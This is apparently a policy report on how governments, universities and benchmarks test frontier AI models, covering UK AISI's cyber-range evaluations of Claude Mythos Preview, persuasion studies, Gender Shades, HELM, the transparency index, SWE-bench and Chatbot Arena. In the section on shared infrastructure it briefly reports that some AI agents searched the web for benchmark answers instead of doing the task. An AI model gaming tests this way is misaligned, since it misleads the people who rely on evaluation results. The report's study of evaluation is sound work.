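On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. It told agencies to design a scheme letting developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval, so CAISI can't stop a release.

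### The EU: legal powers and little testing

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but many work on other things, such as supporting AI start-ups. The Office's initial budget was reportedly about €46.5 million, most of which the Commission moved from existing programmes.

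The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 46 times that amount. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most large developers, though not Meta, have also signed a July 2025 code of practice that commits them to sending the AI Office a report on the risks of each new model.

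The Office can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. This is the strongest power any of the three bodies has, but a company can still release a model without waiting for the Office's approval.

The Office is weaker on expertise, which a regulator needs to make use of a right to demand source code. It hires contractors for much of the expertise it needs. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help measuring the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and manipulation. That is roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget for one year.

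| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Decision of the Commerce Department | AI Act |
| Compute | Priority on national supercomputers | No public machine of its own | None of its own; the EU co-owns several supercomputers |
| Source of models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand access |
| Main publications | Test results, research and free testing software | Guidance, and tests of some models | Rules, guidance and a code of practice |
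| Power over a release | None | None | Can order restriction or withdrawal |

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested it before its release to customers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The simpler is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

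Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attack requires many in sequence. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all. Testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and counted the steps it completed.

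Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Running the test was probably cheap. Ten attempts use at most a billion tokens, about 17 times as many as the 30,000-reply test, which would cost $20,000 at the price assumed for that test. The real price could be higher or lower, because a top model costs more per token but an agent mostly rereads its own earlier text, which developers bill at a lower rate. A university could afford that, but it would have had more trouble building the network and could not have got access to the model.

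The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- the attacker starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in;
- nobody is defending the network, and the security software that many companies use is missing;
- the model loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm.

The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences. The model failed on a second test range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computer part, so the failure is poor evidence about how it would handle the machinery.

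In May, the AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, so a real improvement is likely, but these results don't show that the model became twice as good in a month.

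The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but it is unclear by how much because the test had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with a tight limit on tokens.

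The institute responded by starting work on harder ranges with active defenders and pointing companies to basic security advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. There is no sign that its tests changed the release. Before the institute published anything, Anthropic had announced that it would limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The institute's private feedback may have influenced that decision, but outsiders can't know.

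The AI Security Institute has also measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which suggests how long such a restriction stays useful. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as the April version of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, and no company could shut off access to it.

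### Measuring persuasion

Companies have reason to find out whether their models can hack, because hacking would harm their customers. They have less reason to study how well their models change people's minds, and even less to publish the results. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks in its safety framework in April 2025, but UK AISI has kept working on it.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute, Oxford and other universities, published a study of nearly 77,000 British adults in *Science* in December 2025. Most participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their change of view with that of a control group.

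The researchers varied the models to find out what made them persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than a point. Conversations that contained many factual claims worked best. The most persuasive setup shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they were initially opposed.

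The researchers then checked nearly half a million of the models' claims. The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and the most persuasive set-up got about 30% of its claims wrong, compared with 16% on average. A company could have run this study, but publishing it would have meant telling the public that an easy way to make its product more convincing also makes it less truthful.

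The main limitation is that participants were paid to sit through the conversation. A voter who can close the window would hear much less of the argument. More than a third of the effect remained a month later, which is a lot for a conversation of about ten minutes.

In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, again from the institute and Oxford, released the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. It found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than ratings on a survey scale because donors give up their own money. But the extra money raised may still be small if the canvassers raised little. The preprint had not yet passed peer review.

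### Access on the companies' terms

The most common criticism of UK AISI and CAISI is that they depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and said it gave UK AISI the model only after that. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge it had signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google said it was honouring its commitments. It faced no penalty because no law required it to hand the model over sooner.

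Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, more than two years later, on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still only asking AI companies to be transparent, and he offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

The two bodies reply, in effect, that they get more through cooperation than they would through legal compulsion. UK AISI credits its close relations with companies for "privileged access to their development approaches", and CAISI can point to its 40 evaluations and to the models it received without safeguards. This argument has some merit, because a company that is forced to hand over a model may send the minimum, while one that wants the testers' help will explain how the model works. But it applies only to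 companies that want to cooperate, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

Testers may also get too little time. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they warned that more time could have changed their findings. The 30 days in Trump's order are enough to run existing tests but not to build a new cyber range or recruit 77,000 people for a persuasion study, so testers can look only for dangers they have already prepared for.

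The Mythos Preview results raise a different problem, which is that the version a company supplies for testing before release may be out of date a month later. UK AISI addresses this by continuing to test after release, as it did in May, and says that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimates of what the best models can do. This only works if the company keeps providing new versions.

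NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements gives no rule about publication, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may block or delay a finding. The bodies' past publications give some indication of how much they can disclose. In May 2024 UK AISI reported test results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers couldn't tell which company had made each one. By 2026 it was publishing scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name.

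CAISI has published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations, and the best known since 2025 are of Chinese open-weight models. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example. CAISI can download these models and report on them without anyone's agreement.

In August 2026, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. NIST has published the centre's guidance for companies on preparing for incidents during training and testing, but this does not replace test results on their models.

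The American bodies would presumably defend the secrecy by arguing that a detailed report on a model's weapons capabilities is itself dangerous, and that private feedback gets faults fixed. NIST describes its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". These are reasonable grounds for withholding some findings, but not for withholding the name of each model tested, the date and a one-line result.

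UK AISI has been more willing to state unwelcome conclusions. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the Prime Minister about the risks of AI systems that improve themselves (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he had them publish the letter the next day. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). No company had a veto over the letter, but it was about the industry as a whole, and a company is more likely to object to a report on its own product.

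### Changes of name and mandate

A body created by ministers can change when new ministers take office. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, said its work would not change. He was largely right about the technical programme, which still covers cyberattacks, safeguards, loss of control and influence over people.

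The American change went further. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the new priorities as American competitiveness and foreign threats, including hidden faults in rivals' models. The centre was still meant to evaluate American systems for national security risks, so companies kept sending it their models.

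CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing the news site The Information, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

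Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but if a centre publishes little, outsiders cannot tell whether somebody has changed its conclusions.

When Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, he abolished Britain's science and technology department, which housed UK AISI. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, whose *Machinery of Government changes* presents the move as a way to deliver the government's AI strategy faster. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He has reason to worry, because the institute's technical staff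 could earn much more at the companies whose models they test.

Neither body does much about bias or jobs. UK AISI lists no research area on discrimination. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The British government answered in 2025 that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. That is a fair division of labour if another public body tests for bias, but no public body in either country tests frontier models for bias on anything like the same scale. Universities could take on this work more easily than any other, because bias tests need no classified facilities and Buolamwini and Gebru did theirs with ordinary access.

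### Putting CAISI into law

Congress could protect CAISI from some of this by establishing it in law. In late June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The same committee voted 29–0 to put the NAIRR into law.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present maximum but less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would pay for nearly 400 people at the cost used above. He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He then withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, who chairs the committee, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. As with the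 NAIRR, Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, proposes a larger plan. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the centre and three more months to appoint a director. The director would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, develop testing methods, publish voluntary standards and help other agencies run their own evaluations.

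The draft would also change where CAISI's information comes from. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Licensed private auditors would assess whether the developers of these models comply with the law and adequately protect against catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

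Under the draft, CAISI would analyse the auditors' reports, including reports on companies that prefer not to cooperate, which it can't see now. It would also assess systems using information that is public or that companies volunteer. The draft's definition of catastrophe excludes bias. A separate part of the draft covers effects on jobs and has its own research hub. According to Roll Call, the draft would also override many state AI laws, which could reduce its support among people who want stronger testing.

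A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make testing compulsory but give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company would generally have to act on the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model.

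Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has both and is used to hard deadlines. But it is secretive and uses cyber weapons itself, so the public would probably learn even less from its reviews than from CAISI's. A company would have to follow recommendations that nobody outside government could check.

None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),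 sees support in both parties for making frontier developers manage their risks, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

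## University audits and public benchmarks

UK AISI and CAISI do little testing for bias, the subject of the best-known university audit. In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured the error rates of three of these products by sex and skin type. A follow-up study then measured what the companies had changed, which researchers have done for very few audits.

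### How Gender Shades worked

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set of face photographs because the existing collections were lopsided. In IJB-A, a US government set, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, too few to estimate an error rate reliably. The new set used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments have many women and, between them, a wide range of skin types. Governments publish the portraits online under permissive licences, and a member's name and title usually show whether they are a man or a woman.

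Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point scale that doctors also use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker, so a mistake of one point rarely changes a person's group. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The last column of the table comes from the follow-up.

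| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

IBM's product misclassified roughly 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. The margin of error for a group of 271 is about six percentage points either way, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Yet the companies' products had overall accuracies between 88% and 94%, which each company could truthfully have advertised.

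The paper defines its error rate as the share of a product's "male" or "female" answers that were wrong, but its figures add up only under the usual definition, the share of people in a group whom the product got wrong. For Microsoft, error rates of 10.7% for 566 women and 2.6% for 704 men give 79 mistakes, or 6.2% of everyone, close to the paper's 6.3%. The paper seems to have swapped two labels, but its findings still hold.

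A better objection is that the African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The products still misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women. The South African set has only about 27 lighter-skinned women for comparison, but the pattern matches the full set.

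The audit needed few people and no inside access because anyone could buy the products and they were easy to test. Each gave one of two answers, which a person could mark right or wrong, and testing all three took only 3,810 queries. The companies didn't disclose their training data, so the audit could show that the products failed but not why. A chatbot is much harder to audit this way because it has thousands of uses and most of its answers are not simply right or wrong.

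### What the companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent IBM, Microsoft and Face++ the results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the new versions on the same portraits. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

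The audit probably sped up the changes. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they released their updates, and a year later Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named, still had error rates like those the named companies had started with. This comparison doesn't prove that naming companies makes them improve, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved too.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. The results differed because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer.

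The improvement also covered only one task. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. And to collect more varied faces, IBM used photographs from the website Flickr of people who had never agreed to that use.

### Turning a harm into a benchmark

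A benchmark can have more influence than an audit because it stays in use and developers compete on it, while an audit describes a few products at one date. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks affect what researchers work on and what funders pay for. A university that creates a benchmark companies care about can therefore steer their research without owning a large computer.

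Before a group can build a benchmark for whether models treat job applicants fairly, somebody has to decide that this harm deserves a benchmark more than bad medical advice or invasions of privacy, which is partly a political choice. The group then writes pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name suggests a man or a woman, and asks the model whom to interview. This test is tidy, but in practice a recruiter may ask a model to rank 200 CVs at once, and the model may behave differently then.

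If a model invites about half of the applicants and favours men by three percentage points, the group needs about 4,400 CVs for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing the CVs reduces that number if the model usually gives both versions the same answer. A model that invites nobody would look fair, so the benchmark also has to measure usefulness. The group must then decide how to weigh fairness against usefulness, and two reasonable groups could rank the same models differently.

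The group also has to keep most of the CVs secret, or developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Secrecy is hard to maintain when the model runs on a company's machines, because the group sends the company every question. The group can ask the company not to keep the questions, or it can replace them after use or run the model in a secure setting where the company can't see them. Even questions that stay secret go out of date as models and their uses change.

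### Stanford's HELM

Stanford's HELM is the most ambitious university attempt to measure many qualities of language models at once. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) lists what a good evaluation should cover and then reports how much of that the team covered. HELM tests models on scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language, such as answering questions about school subjects in English. The first version had 16 core scenarios and measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

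Holistic Evaluation of Language Models tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions, using 16 core scenarios and seven measurements. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measurement. To measure fairness, for example, it rewrote some texts in African American English and checked how far accuracy fell. Before the paper, developers had each picked their own tests, and the average model had results on fewer than a fifth of the core scenarios.

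The paper gives an unusually long and useful list of what HELM leaves out. Most of the scenarios are in English, and the seven measurements aren't enough to judge whether a model is responsible. HELM also depended on developers for access. Some let Stanford test models that were not on public sale, but Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of the time, is missing because outsiders couldn't use it.

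HELM's openness also creates a problem, because its questions can end up in the training data of later models. The team publishes the prompts and the models' replies so that anyone can check the scores, and it took many of its questions from datasets that were already public.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second Stanford-led project grades companies instead of models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on how much they disclosed about their main model, and the average was 37 out of 100. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average rose to 58, with higher scores in every area.

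*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators and found an average score of about 41. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. Two team members scored each company separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

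| Company | Score | Sent its own report | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No | No |
| Google | 41 | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | No | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | No | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | No |
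| xAI | 14 | No | No |

Much of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the test. Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. The mix of companies also changed. In 2024, every company in the index had sent a report. The seven that did so in 2025 averaged 54, close to the old figure, while the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, also urges caution about the comparison.

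Some of the decline is real. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon, scored on the same new indicators, lost only two. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the compute and energy used to train its model, but it no longer does. Downloadable weights do not guarantee openness, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below the average.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the index, and ten did not take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One said it was too busy. Another said such transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, a strange excuse, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. This may be because their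 customers ask more questions.

Companies often don't respond to private groups either. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, graded nine companies on safety in July 2026. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to its survey, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral came last and said the method did not suit the way it develops models. A university can't force a company to respond, though it can publish a low score for one that refuses.

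The index measures disclosure, not good conduct. One indicator is whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. As the indicator is worded, a company could earn the point by announcing that it would sue them. The index also has a small conflict of interest, since Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it finalised all the scores before then and that a colleague reviewed his work. Its published timeline has final scoring, writing and release running from September to December, so readers have to trust the team's claim about when scoring ended.

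### How public tests wear out

No company in the index adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Companies train models on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the rest will score 70%, and those ten extra points are often more than the gap between the leading models. Outsiders can estimate the effect by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether scores fall, but this costs nearly as much as writing a new benchmark.

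Benchmarks also saturate, which means the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Errors in the test then matter more than differences between models. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test from Berkeley that HELM includes, contained mistakes. The gap between two models that score 92% and 94% may reflect only how often each one reproduces the test's wrong answers.

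SWE-bench Verified had both problems. The original SWE-bench began at Princeton in 2023. It gives models real bug reports from open-source software and runs automatic tests on their repairs. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to remove unfair tasks, which left the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Companies then quoted their scores on it for every major release.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found the benchmark unreliable, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. About 82 of them (at least 59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems in training. Since 82 problems are 16% of the set, a programmer who solved every problem properly might score only about 84%. A model could score higher by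 luck or by remembering the answers.

OpenAI paid to clean the benchmark, competed on it and then declared it no longer useful. OpenAI's findings are plausible, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. But a company ranked by a test can gain or lose when the test is retired, so it is a poor arrangement for such a company to be the one with the money to check it. The problems and their tests were public, so a university team could have done the same audit with funding.

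### Chatbot Arena

A benchmark can avoid memorised questions by having the public ask new ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which students and staff at Berkeley started in 2023, ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one chatbot beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Companies and journalists soon treated the Arena as the main ranking of chatbots.

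Singh and colleagues examined two million votes on 243 models and found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. After about 1,200 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly ten points. If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high by chance, enough to raise the predicted win rate against an equal model from 50% to 53%. With three versions, the limit that Singh and colleagues suggest, the average excess would be about eight points.

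Large companies also collected more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the votes and questions, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. Singh and colleagues trained a model with increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because they chose a test that resembles the Arena, the result shows how much a company can gain on the leaderboard but is weak evidence of whether its model gets better at anything else.

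The study discloses that most of its authors worked for Cohere, a company whose models the Arena ranked, and that they began it after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals'. The Arena's organisers disputed several of the estimates and argued that it isn't unfair for one company to submit more versions than another. This defence is weak because the advantage came from hiding the bad results. The organisers' strongest point is that testing before release is useful to everyone, and Singh and colleagues agree, provided that the Arena publishes every score.

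By then the organisers were turning the Arena into a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and now sells evaluation services to the developers whose models it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since they are paid by the issuers they rate. Still, the move is understandable, because the project had become essential to an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars and a university laboratory had no dedicated funding to run it.

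### What upkeep needs, and what it costs

The best precedent for lasting public tests is TREC, a yearly contest for search software that NIST has run since 1992. NIST pays people to write new questions and judge the results. An economic study that NIST commissioned in 2010 estimated that each dollar spent on TREC returned between $3.35 and $5.07. NIST's face-recognition tests also solve the secrecy problem, because developers send in their software and NIST runs it on photographs that it never releases. Frontier developers would be much more reluctant to hand over their models, but the method would work for open-weight models.

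Funding also needs to be disclosed from the start. In December 2024, many of the mathematicians who had written questions for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, learned for the first time that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the questions and answers. Epoch AI held back a further set that OpenAI could not see, and said OpenAI had promised not to train on the questions. OpenAI may well have kept that promise, but outsiders have no way to check.

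The price of new benchmark questions varies widely. Humanity's Last Exam, a general test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes and has 2,500 questions, or $200 each. Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 per problem for the hardest level of FrontierMath. At these prices, replacing a quarter of a 1,000-question benchmark every year would cost between $50,000 and $1.9 million for the questions alone.

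Employing an engineer, a subject expert and a statistician would add about $760,000, at the same cost per person as the university audit team described earlier. Running the tests costs little by comparison. The total would be between $0.8 million and $2.7 million a year, so one per cent of the resources in the American task force's plan could maintain one to four such benchmarks. The annual cost is small for a government but large for a university group, and research grants usually pay for new work rather than upkeep.

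Without steady money, the transparency index has come out irregularly. Its makers call it annual, but the first three editions appeared in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The third took the team a year, and Exame was still reporting it as the current edition in October 2026. An AI agent helped search for companies' disclosures, and on average it found more that the team had missed than the team found that it had missed. It also returned irrelevant material, so the experts still had to check everything.

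### Shared infrastructure

Several groups have proposed sharing testing infrastructure so that each university doesn't have to build its own. In October 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton released the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents through nine benchmarks with common software. They made more than 21,000 test runs on nine models for about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each pairing of a model and a benchmark. Reading the logs was the most valuable part because it revealed that some agents had searched the web for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the task, which nobody would have noticed from the scores.

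In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and other organisations, proposed a common format for reporting test results so that people could compare scores from different laboratories. The idea is sensible and inexpensive, but it depends on developers choosing to use the format. Governments have been vaguer. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST and other agencies to support the science of measuring AI and to invest in testing facilities, but gave no budget.

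Much of this work also depends on a few people. Kapoor and Shayne Longpre both co-wrote the transparency index and the Chatbot Arena study. Kapoor also led the agent leaderboard, and Longpre led the safe-harbour proposal. If either took a job in industry, as Klyman did, several projects would lose an author. Public money for upkeep would therefore do more good funding permanent jobs than another round of prizes for new questions.

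## Models built by universities and public bodies

Better tests help outsiders judge companies' existing models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also asked that universities be able to build their own models in the public interest. Supporters want such models for three purposes: to give auditors a comparison when they examine companies, to give scientists something to study, or to give people an alternative to commercial services. These purposes need very different levels of performance, and a government that doesn't decide which one it is paying for will probably be disappointed.

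### What a public model would be for

Thompson argued that an auditor sometimes needs a second model to compare with the company's. Suppose a chatbot favours male applicants by three percentage points in the CV test described earlier, and its developer replies that any model trained on web text would do the same. Testing the chatbot again can't settle this, but an auditor could train two models that differ in one respect, such as whether their training data show men and women equally often in each occupation. The result would show whether the bias is avoidable and how much accuracy is lost by avoiding it.

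The auditor's models have to be about as good at the task as the company's, because a model that is bad at reading CVs may look fair for that reason alone. A model a year or two behind the frontier would be good enough for judging CVs. To test for a danger that appears only in the most capable systems, such as the ability to carry out a long cyberattack, the auditor would need access to the company's own model. Companies also keep their training data secret, so nobody can build a model that differs from theirs in only one respect. A comparison model can therefore show what is possible, but not why the company's model behaves as it does.

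Scientists need complete records of a model's training more than they need high performance. To find out whether a model learned a fact from one document or from a thousand, they need the training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved during training. A small model with all of these is more useful for that question than a frontier model without them.

A service has to be good enough for people to choose it over the commercial alternatives. That doesn't always require a frontier model, since an office that translates letters doesn't need one that can prove theorems. But a general assistant for the whole public would compete directly with the best products on the market, so lagging behind matters most for that purpose.

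### Who would pay for public AI, run it and govern it

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define public AI as models that anyone can use and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. (Bau leads the shared facility for studying open-weight models at Northeastern University.) The institutions they have in mind include a public option, like a state-run bank that competes with private ones; a national agency similar to a health service; and a set of library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models. Governments would pay for these but needn't do the engineering themselves. Vincent and colleagues think governments are good at bringing contractors together for a shared project, as they did for the COVID-19 vaccines and the human genome.

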